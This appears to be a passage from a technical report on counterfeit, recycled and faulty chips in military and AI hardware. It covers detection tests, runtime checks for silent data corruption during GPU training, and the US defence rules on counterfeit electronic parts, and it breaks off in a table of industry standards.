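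Average precision, the score that detector developers usually report, may also hide the effects of a faulty chip. It pools the objects from all test images. Qutub and colleagues show that this score can stay almost the same when a fault adds many low-confidence false detections, even though these could matter for safety. A military buyer who compares two modules by average precision could therefore accept the worse one. Qutub and colleagues propose counting the share of images in which a fault changes the number of false or missed objects.

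For a large force of cheap drones, silent faults may make little difference to the success rate. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 drones have a faulty module, ten times Meta's rate, and that each fault lowers the chance of success by 8 percentage points, the largest drop in the drone study. The force would lose about eight missions, which it would not notice among its losses to jamming and gunfire. Recurring errors could raise the number, but the main concern would still be the few errors that lead a weapon to the wrong target.

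None of these studies reports a real accident that investigators traced to a counterfeit or diverted chip. The researchers ran simulations and did not review accident records, so this is weak evidence about whether one has happened. Investigators would have to recover the chip from the wreck to test it, and chips rarely survive when a weapon explodes on impact.

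## Trials of tests that look for counterfeit chips before installation

Laboratories can often show that a chip has false markings or an earlier owner, but they find it harder to measure how worn it is. Most of their tests do not check whether the chip computes correctly. Many destroy the chip or need a known good one for comparison, which makes them hard to apply to AI accelerators.

### From the microscope to the test bench

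Laboratories usually start with quick tests that leave the chip intact and save slow or destructive ones for parts that already look suspicious. Guin and colleagues describe the main methods, which industry standards also recommend. The table lists what each method can reveal about the three types of counterfeit most likely to make computing errors. A golden reference is a known good chip of the same model.

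| Test | Recycled chip | Remarked chip | Out-of-spec chip | Golden reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Old solder, bent pins | Traces of earlier markings | Usually nothing | Useful, not essential |
| X-ray | Broken wires | Wrong silicon inside | Missing or broken wires | Needed, or other chips from the lot |
| Acoustic microscopy | Layers that came apart during removal | Sanding marks | Cracks and gaps | Useful, not essential |
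| Material analysis | Metal from old solder | Residue from blasting | Usually nothing | Needed, or the maker's data |
| Opening the package | Weakened wire bonds | Another maker's silicon | Visible damage | Needed to judge wire strength |
| Electrical tests | Slower circuits | Failure at the claimed speed or temperature | Failure to meet the maker's limits | Useful, but a datasheet can replace it |

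In a visual inspection, a technician examines the chip's package and pins at less than 10× magnification. Some signs of counterfeiting are visible without a reference chip for comparison. Guin and colleagues show an Intel chip with the imprint of a heat sink, which a new chip would not have, and Nasir described a plastic processor with a production date of 2030. Counterfeiters remove markings by blasting the package with a fine powder such as aluminium oxide, and technicians may need more than 200× magnification to see the traces.

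X-ray images show the silicon and the thin wires that connect it to the pins. In one lot, they showed silicon of two sizes in chips that should have been identical. Laboratories without a golden reference compare chips within the lot, but this does not help if every chip contains the same wrong silicon.

In acoustic microscopy, a technician puts the chip in water or alcohol and scans it with ultrasound. Air gaps stand out in the image, revealing cracks and separated layers. This test is more relevant than most physical tests to whether a chip produces wrong results, because separated layers can cause intermittent faults.

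Material analysis identifies the elements and compounds in the package and pins. A chip pulled from a circuit board had a thicker coating on its pins than known good samples, and the coating contained lead, a metal common in older solder.

Opening the package exposes the silicon, which often shows its maker's name, a part number and a year. GAO's laboratory found a competitor's silicon inside two memory chips this way. Technicians can also pull on the wires bonded to the silicon. According to *Building Trust in Microelectronics* (2023), long use may weaken these bonds, so wires that come off more easily than those in a reference chip suggest that the chip has been used before.

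Only electrical tests run the chip. Parametric tests measure voltages, currents and delays, functional tests check that the chip does its job, and structural tests send patterns through built-in test circuits to look for faulty gates. A functional test across the full temperature range can expose a commercial chip marked as military grade.

Out-of-spec chips are the hardest to detect because their package, markings and silicon may all be genuine, so they can pass every physical test. A laboratory needs electrical tests about as thorough as those the chip failed at the factory to expose one, and few buyers can afford such tests for a complex chip.

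Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) report in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that the most conclusive detection methods take days to weeks per device, so laboratories apply them to small samples. They propose a quicker check, mainly to find tampering, that compares a chip's power consumption with that of normal chips. They also warn that genuine aged parts and counterfeits can look alike electrically. This is a bigger problem for someone who has to prove fraud than for a buyer who only wants to avoid worn chips.

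### Software that inspects photographs

Software can speed up visual inspection. In *FedEDAuth*, a study of how companies could share an inspection system without sharing their images, Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on chip photographs. It sorted 94.17% of test images correctly and caught 95.11% of the counterfeits. The researchers simulated the counterfeits by using software to add scratches, smudges and fading to 3,000 of their 6,387 chip photographs, and they kept all images at 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the artificial scratches. Lodge and colleagues cite a 2024 system that learned from microscope images of authentic chips and reached 83%.

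Even at the higher figure, the classifier would raise many false alarms in practice. Nearly half of the test images showed counterfeits, and the results imply that the classifier flagged about 6% of the genuine chips. In a lot of 1,000 chips with 50 counterfeits, it would flag about 48 counterfeits and about 60 genuine chips. A laboratory would have to examine all the flagged chips by other means, and more than half would be genuine.

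### What passes an electrical test

ERAI's reports offer a rough check on electrical testing. Akhoundov found that 24% of the roughly 515 suspect counterfeits reported in 2025 had passed electrical testing, 12% had failed it and 64% had no reported result. Two thirds of those with a result had therefore passed.

Reporting distorts both numbers, so they do not show that electrical tests miss two thirds of counterfeits. Companies often leave tests that a part passed out of their reports, so the number of passes is probably too low. If half of the 330 parts without a result had also passed and the rest were never tested, the share of passes would rise to 82%.

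The number of failures is also too low. A genuine part can be defective, so ERAI classes a part that failed only an electrical test as nonconforming unless other evidence suggests counterfeiting. Some of the roughly 230 nonconforming entries may be counterfeits that nobody examined further. If 100 of them were counterfeit, the share of passes would fall to 43%.

The records also exclude any counterfeit that passed all of its buyer's tests. They are good evidence that electrical tests alone miss many counterfeits, but they cannot be used to calculate a miss rate.

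### A classifier trained only on new chips

Statistical methods look for the small changes that wear causes in a chip's measurements. New chips also differ from one another because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, so the software has to distinguish wear from this variation.

Huang, Carulli and Makris (2012), in *Parametric counterfeit IC detection via Support Vector Machines*, trained a classifier using only new chips, which avoids having to collect examples of every kind of used chip. The classifier treats each chip's measurements as a point in space, draws a boundary around the points from new chips, and classes any chip outside it as used.

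Guin and colleagues describe a trial on 313 microprocessors from different production lots. The researchers took 49 measurements of each chip, including its minimum working voltage, maximum clock speed and idle current. They then ran the chips under stress to imitate ageing and repeated the measurements at four later times. They condensed the 49 measurements into 9 combined values because many carried overlapping information. A classifier trained on half of the new chips correctly identified every chip as new or aged.

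The classifier raised no false alarms on about 157 new chips it had not seen, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 2%. A bigger limitation is that the "used" chips were the same chips after laboratory stress. No dealer had removed them from a board or stored them. The measurements also came from the maker's production tests, which a buyer outside the authorised channel can seldom obtain. Guin and colleagues call the results encouraging but say the method needs more research.

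### Comparing a chip with itself

Path-delay fingerprints identify used chips by the slowdown that ageing causes. Engineers choose circuit paths that age at known rates, measure each path's delay by raising the clock speed until the path fails, and compare the pattern of delays with that of new chips. Guin and colleagues describe a simulation of 45-nanometre circuits in which this method distinguished every chip with three months of use from the new ones.

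Real chips may vary more than a simulation assumes, and comparing paths within one chip removes much of that variation. As an illustration, suppose that the delay of a path varies between new chips with a standard deviation of 5%, and that wear adds 10%. If an engineer accepts false alarms for 2.5% of new chips, the test flags delays more than 9.8% above average and catches only about half of the worn chips. Now suppose that the difference between two neighbouring paths has a standard deviation of only 1%, and that wear slows one path by 5% more than the other. At the same false alarm rate, the limit falls to about 2%, and the test catches more than 99% of worn chips.

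*Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) simulates a test that detects recycled chips by comparing delays in paths that age quickly with delays in paths that age slowly. After one month of simulated use, the measured shift between the two groups was about 20 times as large as in a new chip in one test circuit and about 45 times as large in the other.

For *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022), Isaka, Shintani and colleagues bought 35 Xilinx FPGAs from different distributors and configured each with 42,112 ring oscillators, which are loops of gates that switch back and forth and slow down as they age. Neighbouring columns of a new chip should oscillate at nearly the same speed. If a previous owner's circuit occupied part of the chip, the columns on either side of that part's edge should oscillate at different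 speeds.

The researchers ran circuits on nine of the FPGAs at 135 °C for one to six hours, which they estimate equals 3 to 18 days of normal use. Their method caught eight of the nine, missing one of the two least-used chips, and raised no false alarms among the 35 new chips. This is a good result because most recycled chips have probably been used for far longer. However, the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the data, and with only 35 new chips, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

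An older method that had performed well in its own published trial classed all nine aged FPGAs as new. Isaka and colleagues attribute this to having let the chips rest for several days before measuring them. Some of the wear reverses during such a rest, so a trial that measures chips immediately after stress may overstate how well a method would work on chips that have sat on a dealer's shelf.

### Wear in the memory's starting pattern

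Static memory (SRAM), which forms a processor's caches and registers, also retains signs of past use. The two halves of each cell compete when the power comes on, and the outcome determines whether the cell starts at 0 or 1. Storing the same bit for a long time wears one half more than the other, so a cell that has mostly held 0 becomes more likely to start at 1.

In *Silicon Dating* (2020), Williams, Lind and colleagues relied on this pattern to detect used microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and machines. In new chips of one model, about 52% of memory cells started at 1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between chips. The share rose by 8.8 points in three chips that the researchers aged by the equivalent of five years with only zeros in memory. Ordinary software stores a mixture of zeros and ones, which weakens the trace. With accelerated ageing on typical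 programs, the method classified 84.1% of chips correctly after the equivalent of five years, but only 72.9% after five months. Knowing which software had run raised these figures to 92.0% and 82.8%. The samples of new chips were small, at 18, 6 and 2 for the three models.

Natural ageing leaves a fainter trace in chips than laboratory ageing. Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, studied 154 boards that researchers in France had used for 2 to 18 months. The boards had run many different programs, as second-hand chips may have done. The team's software estimated a board's time in use with an average error of 24%. When it sorted the boards into six-month bands, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was only slightly above 0.6.

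Counting the memory cells that start at 1 can fail to identify used chips if the stored data were balanced between 0s and 1s. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) reports that aging chips by writing random bits to them shifted this count unpredictably, so it no longer distinguished used chips from new ones.

### Sensors and identities built into the chip

Manufacturers could make wear much easier to measure by building a sensor into each chip. Guin and colleagues describe one with two ring oscillators, one that runs during normal use and one that is mostly off. The difference between their speeds shows roughly how long the chip has been used. Another design counts clock cycles and stores the total in write-once memory, so a counterfeiter cannot erase it. This counter does not depend on how quickly the transistors age, but takes up more space. The University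 of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection & Avoidance* page lists a 2024 design that uses a chip's voltage regulator as the sensor.

*Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits* proposes a sensor that records permanent damage from hot carrier injection. In simulations of 65-nanometre chips, a random sample of 130 was enough to identify a recycled batch at a significance level of 0.01, meaning that about 1 in 100 tests of new batches would give a false alarm. The method cannot test chips already on the market that lack the sensor.

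A physical unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip by its small manufacturing differences. In one design, the tester sends a string of bits, called the challenge, which selects two paths through the chip. A signal travels along each path, and the chip's response is 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrives first. The maker records many challenges and responses before selling the chip. Later, a tester sends one of the recorded challenges and compares the response with the record. A clone should fail, and a remarked chip should match a record for a different grade from the one on its label.

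A PUF match would not reveal wear, because a recycled chip should respond as it did when new, apart from small changes that ageing causes. PUF checks also require the maker to keep a database and let buyers use it. Attackers have built machine-learning models that imitate some PUFs, according to *Building Trust in Microelectronics*.

### How many chips to test

When a test is slow or destructive, a buyer has to rely on a sample. If a share *p* of a large lot is counterfeit and the test catches a share *d* of the counterfeits it examines, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips exposes at least one is

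1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ.

Suppose 5% of the lot is counterfeit. If the test catches every counterfeit (*d* = 1), testing 45 chips has a 90% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). If the test catches only three in four counterfeits, the chance falls to 82% (1 − 0.9625⁴⁵), and the buyer would need to test 61 chips to get back to 90%.

Rarer counterfeits are much harder to find. If only 1% of the lot is counterfeit, a perfect test on 45 chips finds at least one counterfeit just 36% of the time. If all 45 chips pass, testers can rule out only counterfeit shares above about 6.4% at the 95% confidence level.

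The formula also assumes that the buyer chooses the sample at random. In the C-27J case, the Shenzhen company selected the 18 genuine chips that the distributor tested, so testing more chips chosen by the company would not have helped.

### What carries over to AI accelerators

Destructive sampling makes little sense for GPUs. Cao and colleagues give a second-hand price of $18,500 for an H100, so opening 45 would destroy about $830,000 of hardware. A buyer of 128 GPUs would lose more than a third of the order.

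However, the high price makes it easier to justify nondestructive testing of every GPU. Even a $500 test would add less than 3% to the price of an H100. Visual inspection and a speed benchmark would catch plastic processors and older chips with new labels. They would be much less likely to catch a worn genuine chip, since standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance.

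Several physical tests also work poorly on accelerators. Large accelerator packages connect the silicon through tiny solder bumps instead of wires, so wire-pull tests do not apply. X-ray and ultrasound could in principle reveal cracked joints and separated layers, but the processor, memory stacks, silicon slab and base overlap in a simple image. A technician would also need a good reference to interpret the differences between a reworked package and a new one, and a buyer outside the authorised channel may not have one. Renting a genuine H100 from a cloud company would provide a reference for speed, but the owner would be unlikely to let anyone X-ray it.

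Methods that compare a chip with itself should work best on the FPGAs in drones and radars, because the buyer can configure ring oscillators on them. The owner of a GPU cannot add circuits to it and normally cannot read the starting pattern of its caches. Even an owner who could read the pattern might find it hard to interpret, because the data in a GPU's caches changes constantly and may leave no consistent trace. Nvidia would be better able to run such tests, since it designs the chips and their test circuits, but it cannot legally support restricted chips in China.

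Little public work on testing covers accelerators. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) covered updated test standards, AI-based inspection and how to judge risk when the evidence conflicts. In the university's summary of the event, the topic closest to AI hardware is testing memory chips, including GDDR, the type used on graphics cards.

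### Attestation and two second-hand H100s

Recent data-centre GPUs can prove their identity by attestation. Each chip contains a secret key from the factory. The buyer's software sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a message containing that number and a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signed with the key. The software then checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates and the fingerprint against approved firmware. The random number prevents a fake from replaying an old message.

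Passing attestation is strong evidence that a chip is not a dummy or a relabelled chip of another model, because neither has the right key. But the key doesn't change as the chip ages, so a GPU with five years of heavy use, a cracked solder joint or a multiplier that sometimes fails can still pass if the part that signs works.

In *GPU authenticity*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer describes "a couple of" second-hand H100 cards in the PCIe version, which fits a standard server slot. The cards showed the device number 0x2330, which belongs to the SXM5 version, a module for specialised server boards. The documentation gives 0x2331 for the PCIe version. Each card also had a "warranty void if removed" sticker over a screw, which the buyer did not expect on a card from the factory. Otherwise the cards looked fine.

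A reply gave instructions for running attestation, which requires an Intel or AMD server processor with matching security features. According to the reply, passing would indicate a real H100 chip, but a chip moved from an SXM5 module to a PCIe card would also pass.

Such a transplant is plausible, because Gamers Nexus found workshops that build cards from salvaged processors, but the post does not prove that one took place. The cards might have had the wrong firmware, or the documentation might not have covered every genuine card. The stickers are weak evidence, since an honest reseller could have added them. Nobody in the thread reported an attestation result, an X-ray or a computing error.

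A speed test might not reveal a transplanted chip. Inspecting the board and solder joints would be more likely to reveal one, but the buyer would still have to check whether the cards calculated correctly.

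## Checks that catch wrong results while chips are running

An operator can check a chip's results without knowing where the chip came from. Software can compare the results with a known correct answer or a second computation, or test whether they obey an arithmetic rule that holds for every correct result. Operators can also watch a training run for warning signs such as invalid numbers or a jump in the loss. The best systems have caught most of the known incidents on large training jobs while slowing the jobs by about 1%. However, the checks that use the least computation miss many errors, and the most dependable ones need a second chip, which some owners don't have.

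### Stress tests against known answers

A stress test runs a demanding calculation and compares the output with a stored correct answer. Providers can run such tests only between customers, as Ma and colleagues point out, so a machine that starts making errors partway through a months-long training run may go unnoticed until the run ends.

Estimates of how many faulty GPUs such tests catch differ widely. Zheng and colleagues reported that synthetic tests, such as long loops of matrix multiplication, miss more than 60%. Lei and colleagues say that Nvidia's extended diagnostics catch about 70%, but take more than eight hours to find one faulty GPU. The estimates may differ because they describe different tests. Both count only the faulty GPUs that someone eventually found, so the true miss rates are probably higher.

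Tests that use real work are more promising. Zheng and colleagues found 10 of their 23 defective GPUs by running production jobs as offline tests. They found the other 13 only after those GPUs had interrupted training.

Intermittent faults are the main reason a bad chip passes. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU that they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a single run has a 2% chance of exposing the fault, and 50 runs have a chance of

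1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A tester would need 114 runs to reach 90%.

Short tests are even worse at catching faults that appear only under heat or heavy load, such as signals that arrive late on an aged path. A test that lasts a few minutes can end before the chip reaches its working temperature, and a test of one GPU in an otherwise idle server puts little strain on the shared power supply and cooling. Checking a chip closely can also hide its faults, as happened with Node 14 in Ma and colleagues' study. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked the same on the defective GPUs as on sound ones, so the GPUs did not have to overheat to fail.

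Whether a test finds a defect also depends on which calculations it runs. One defective GPU gave wrong products only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Four others made errors in matrix multiplication in 32-bit, 64-bit or integer formats but multiplied correctly in the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16, so a test limited to 16-bit arithmetic would have missed their defects. A buyer of used GPUs should therefore test for hours instead of minutes, load every GPU in the server at once, and include the formats and data that the intended job will use.

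### Repeating the calculation on a second chip

Running the same work on two chips lets the check use real data as it arrives, because it needs no stored answer. The check works only if two sound chips give identical results, so the software has to fix the order of additions, as the compiler did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. In ByteDance's production jobs, this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

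Ma and colleagues recommend recomputation as probably the best way to detect silent errors reliably. They suggest having a spare machine repeat the work of one other machine at every training step and compare the gradients. They say this resembles Google's use of standby machines to scan for silent errors while training Gemini.

The weakness of this method is delay. Suppose that one of *N* machines is faulty and makes an error in a fraction *r* of steps. If the spare chooses a machine at random each time, it picks the faulty one with probability 1/*N*, and that machine errs in the same step with probability *r*. The chance of detection per step is *r*/*N*, so the average wait is

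*N* / *r* steps.

With *N* = 1,024 and *r* = 0.01, the average wait would be 102,400 steps, or almost 12 days at 10 seconds per step. About 37% of waits would be longer.

In that time the faulty machine gets an average of *N*/*r* × *r* = *N* steps wrong, or 1,024. This average does not depend on *r*, because a machine that errs less often takes proportionally longer to catch. Ten spares would cut the wait to 10,240 steps and the bad steps to about 102, for roughly 1% more hardware. If the model is too large for one machine, each spare has to be a whole group of machines, which costs more.

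With Gemini 2.5, Google later repeated only the steps that looked suspicious. This avoids the long wait for random checks to find errors that leave a visible sign, but random checks are still useful because they can also catch errors that look normal.

A more thorough option is to run every operation twice. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, reduces the overhead by using activation checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that discards some results of the forward pass and recalculates them later. The system compares the two versions and does the remaining duplicate work while GPUs would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 3% to 14% on up to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

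Activation checkpointing normally repeats a calculation on the same GPU, so it could miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer both times. Every faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues observed gave wrong results only some of the time, and a repeat on the same chip would usually expose such errors. But some of the GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study gave a wrong result in every repetition. Repeating the calculation on a second chip catches both kinds of fault, unless that chip has the same defect.

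When a calculation is repeated on a spare chip as a check, the spare can also be the faulty one. If the two results differ, the calculation must be repeated on a third chip to find out which is wrong. This is a minor problem for a company whose chips are nearly all sound, but a more serious one for the owner of a mixed second-hand batch.

### Checksums

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Take

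*A* = [1 2; 3 4] and *B* = [5 6; 7 8], with the product *C* = [19 22; 43 50].

The rows of *C* add up to 41 and 93. Software can also get these totals by adding up the rows of *B* (11 and 15) and multiplying *A* by those sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit produces 48 instead of 50, the second row of *C* adds up to 91, and the mismatch reveals the error.

A second checksum with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on can locate the error, as *V-ABFT* (2026) explains. In this example, the weighted sum of the second row should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143 but is 139. Dividing the weighted difference, 4, by the plain difference, 2, gives 2, so the error is in the second column and the software can correct it. This works only when a row has a single error, but a fault in a GPU's control logic can corrupt whole blocks of results.

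Checksums add fairly little computing time. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that one GPU implementation, FT-GEMM, slows matrix multiplication by 8.89% on average. The checksum calculated from the input matrices rarely matches the one calculated from the product exactly, because the two calculations round differently. The software therefore needs a threshold for the difference, which causes false alarms if it is too low and lets real errors through if it is too high.

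The standard threshold depends on the number of terms in each sum multiplied by the format's rounding unit, and the theory behind it holds only when this product is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in BF16, so the threshold has no theoretical basis in the format that most training uses.

Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their 15 faulty machines, using 32-bit arithmetic because of this limit. The checksums raised frequent alarms on Node 14 but few or none on the others. With BF16, the same threshold raised false alarms on sound machines. The researchers suggest that the checksums may have missed errors because many were too small to cross the threshold, because the checksums slowed the machines enough to suppress the faults, or because the faults lie outside matrix multiplication. The switch to 32-bit arithmetic may also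 have changed which errors occurred.

The ByteDance data from Zheng and colleagues support the idea that many faults lie outside matrix multiplication. Only about 17% of the defective GPUs first showed an error in a plain matrix multiplication. Others first failed in attention, normalisation, or the routing of data between parts of a model, though some of these operations also include matrix multiplications.

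*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) replaced the theoretical threshold with a measured one. Khosla recorded about 80 million rounding differences from correct BF16 multiplications and set the threshold so that roughly one multiplication in a million would cause a false alarm. The checksum then caught 304 of 400 flipped exponent bits (76%), short of Khosla's preset target of 90%. It caught none of 600 flips in the low mantissa bits, but those misses matter less. The test altered only single bits in the results of completed multiplications, so 76% is not an estimate of how many real faults a checksum would catch.

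A tensor core adds up its BF16 products in 32-bit precision and rounds only the final total. AEGIS, the ByteDance system that Lei and colleagues describe, works around the rounding problem by calculating its checksums from the 32-bit totals before they are rounded. In an injection test, rounding noise hid an error when the checksum used the rounded results, but the error stood out clearly when it used the 32-bit totals.

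AEGIS supplements its checksum by repeating suspicious calculations later, while the GPU is waiting for other GPUs, and by comparing results that training already calculates twice. It checks only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time. On jobs with around 10,000 GPUs, it slowed training by 0.86% and caught 18 of the 19 known incidents. That is the best published result from production, but no one can count the errors that escaped every check.

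### Invalid numbers and loss spikes

Checking the loss for NaN takes almost no computation. When the check finds one, the training software skips that step and halves the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps small gradients within the range of the number format. Tyagi and colleagues compared simulated faulty runs with and without this check. When faults struck at least 5% of steps in FP16, the most common problem was a crash without the check and a brief loss spike with it.

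The check for invalid numbers does not detect errors that stay finite. It misses the gradual drift that Tyagi and colleagues found, and some FP16 runs finished with a perplexity up to 600% above normal. The check made such results rarer but did not eliminate them. Most of the incidents that AEGIS caught had not triggered an alarm for invalid numbers.

Watching the loss has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss moved by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues make the same point in *OpGuard* about the loss and the gradient norm, which combine millions of operations and so dilute an error in any one.

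Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the optimiser's weight updates. If this size jumps far more than usual, their software repeats the last training step. Across three model sizes, this brought the final loss back to its fault-free level (3.50 instead of 3.61 for the smallest) and slowed training by about 1%. But they switched off the injected faults during the repeat, so the second attempt was always correct, whereas a worn GPU might make the same error again.

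Xia and colleagues compared several checks on the same injected faults, which occurred in almost every step. The table gives the results for a Llama model with about a billion weights. "Extra loss" is how much the final loss exceeded that of a fault-free run.

| Check | Slowdown | Extra loss, 10 wrong values per fault | Extra loss, 100,000 wrong values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.017 | Training collapsed |
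| Loss spikes | About 0% | 0.017 | 0.115 |
| Invalid numbers | About 0% | 0.017 | 0.118 |
| Checksums on attention | 7.7% | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| Size of weight changes (Altenbernd and colleagues) | 12.1% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| TrainSDC (Xia and colleagues) | 1.7% | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The two checks with almost no overhead prevented a collapse but did nothing against small errors. The method of Altenbernd and colleagues had a much higher relative overhead here than in their own test, probably because its overhead per step is fixed and their steps processed about ten times as many text sequences.

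TrainSDC calculates the queries and keys of attention twice and compares each GPU's results with the median of the others. It also multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and divides them by the same factor afterwards. Larger numbers have more exponent bits set to 1, so a flipped bit tends to shrink a gradient rather than greatly increase it. TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

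Xia and colleagues designed both the best-performing method and the faults used to test it, which favours their system. The scaling protects against random flips in exponent bits, which are less common in simulated hardware faults than in these tests. Their faults also never recurred when the software repeated a calculation. On a second model, TrainSDC's slowdown was 6.8%, and its comparison between GPUs caught only 7 of 48 small faults.

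### Quarantine

Detecting an error helps only if the operator can find the faulty chip and remove it. According to the online note *Silent data corruption*, the usual first response is to reload a saved copy of the model and rerun the same steps to see whether the problem returns. A software bug should return at the same point, while an intermittent hardware fault may not.

Rerunning training from a saved copy can give confusing results. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same saved copy on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two, which looked like a software bug, but not in the next two. It spiked again in four of the remaining six, at different steps. The engineers took machines offline to look for a defective GPU only after that.

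SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves that process identical data and compares digital fingerprints of their results at a few points, which slows the job by 3%. This identifies the group of machines with the fault within hours. Engineers remove that group and resume training, then find the individual GPU offline in less than an hour by comparing every intermediate result. Doing the full comparison during the search would be impractical because taking fingerprints after every operation made the job almost eight times as slow. The system has resolved 40 incidents.

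Removing the faulty GPU does not repair the model. If a fault visibly affects one step in 10,000, Zheng and colleagues estimate that at least ten saved copies contain errors by the time anyone notices, so an operator who keeps only the latest few may have no clean copy left.

### Who can afford the checks

No public trial has compared these checks across different kinds of owner, so the comparison rests on what each check requires.

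A large cloud company can use all of these checks. It has spare machines, engineers who can make calculations run in a fixed order, and so many GPUs that a 1% slowdown costs less than a few ruined weeks of training.

A small firm with second-hand cards can afford more checks than it might expect. With 16 servers and one spare, the average wait in the earlier example falls from 102,400 steps to 1,600, although the spare adds about 6% to the hardware. Eight used V100s for the spare server would cost about $1,600 at the price the Cambridge researchers paid, whereas eight used H100s would cost $148,000. For inference, the firm could repeat one answer in 100 on another GPU. It would then catch a card that spoils one answer in 50 after about 5,000 answers, 100 of them spoiled. Skilled staff may be harder to find than hardware, though public tools help somewhat. *From Tool State to Scientific Action*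 (2026) describes one such tool, Aritheia, as a way to detect numerical errors on Nvidia GPUs. Aritheia tests each GPU separately, so it needs no spare, but a fixed set of tests may not trigger a fault that depends on the owner's data.

A laboratory with smuggled chips can run most of the same software, because recomputation and checksums work without Nvidia's help. Expertise is not necessarily a barrier in China, where ByteDance built both AEGIS and SDCHunter. Quarantining a faulty GPU is harder, because the laboratory may struggle to replace it. The laboratory might keep using the GPU for work that seems unaffected, such as 16-bit inference, which is risky because defective GPUs usually get worse.

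A drone with one module has the fewest options. If its detector handles 10 frames a second, running each frame twice leaves only 50 milliseconds per pass and would miss a defect that makes the same error both times. Checksums would take less time but cover only part of the calculation. The drone could also process a stored test image in place of every hundredth frame and compare the output with the known answer, which uses 1% of its frames. A fault that corrupts every frame would show up within 10 seconds. One that corrupts 1% of frames would take about 17 minutes on average to show up, possibly longer than the flight, and one that the test image never triggers would not show up. If a check does find a fault, the drone has no replacement chip, so it can only abort the mission or hand control to a person.

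## Supply-chain rules and the evidence on whether they work

American rules on chips mostly control who made a part, who sold it and where it may go. They do much less to ensure that it computes correctly, so a chip can comply with all of them and still corrupt data. The rules have probably made it harder to sell counterfeits to defence contractors and to hide smuggled accelerators, but nobody has measured by how much.

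### Section 818 and its contract clauses

The Senate inquiry into counterfeit parts led Congress to include Section 818 in the annual defence act for 2012. Section 818 makes contractors responsible for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts, and normally stops them from charging the government for the parts or for replacing them. A contractor would now usually have to pay for a repair like the $2.7 million one on the THAAD missile computers, and can recover the money only if the Defense Department has approved its detection system, the parts came from a permitted source, and it reported the problem within 60 days. The act also set a maximum prison sentence of 20 years for a first offence of trafficking in counterfeit military goods.

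The department applies Section 818 through two standard clauses in its procurement rules, the DFARS. Clause 252.246-7007, introduced in 2014, requires larger contractors to run a system to detect and avoid counterfeits. The system must cover 12 elements, including staff training, testing, quarantine of suspect parts and control of obsolete ones. Contractors must also screen warnings from GIDEP, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, a database in which agencies and companies report bad parts. If auditors find serious gaps, the department can withhold some of the contractor's payments.

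Clause 252.246-7008, added in 2016, sets the order in which a contractor may look for a part:

1. The maker, its authorised suppliers, or sellers that get their stock only from them. The contractor must use these sources while the part is in production or they have it in stock.
2. A seller that the contractor has vetted, if the part is out of production and the first group has none. Section 818 originally called these sellers trusted suppliers. The contractor checks them against recognised industry standards and answers for the authenticity of what they sell.
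3. Anyone else, if neither works. The contractor must then promptly tell the government's contracting officer in writing, and inspect, test and authenticate the part. The same duties apply if it cannot confirm that a part is unused and has not been mixed with used ones.

Suppose a contractor needs 200 units of a discontinued FPGA for a radar. The authorised distributors have none, so it goes to a broker it has vetted. The broker's earliest record is an invoice from another broker, so the contractor cannot trace the chips back to the maker and has to test them. If the tests uncover sanding marks, the contractor quarantines the chips and reports them to the contracting officer and GIDEP within 60 days. It may not return them to the broker, who could resell them.

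Tracing and testing requirements work better against careless sellers than against determined ones. Steve Kim forged the tracing documents for his fans, and Rogelio Vasquez had a laboratory omit the revealing checks from a test report. A contractor that relies on a seller's documents gets little protection from either requirement unless it contacts the maker or the laboratory itself.

The clauses also leave out much of the hardware used for military AI. They apply when a contractor supplies electronic parts, including parts inside larger equipment. If a contractor trains a target-recognition model on rented GPUs and delivers only the software, the clauses do not seem to cover those GPUs, because the contractor supplies no parts. They do cover the module that runs the model in a drone.

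### Four industry standards

The "recognised industry standards" come mainly from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Each of its four main standards on counterfeit electronics is for a different kind of company:

| Standard | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AS5553 | Companies that buy parts and build them into equipment | A plan for choosing suppliers, checking parts and dealing with suspect ones |
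| AS6081 | Independent distributors | Vetting of sources, inspection of lots and records for the customer |
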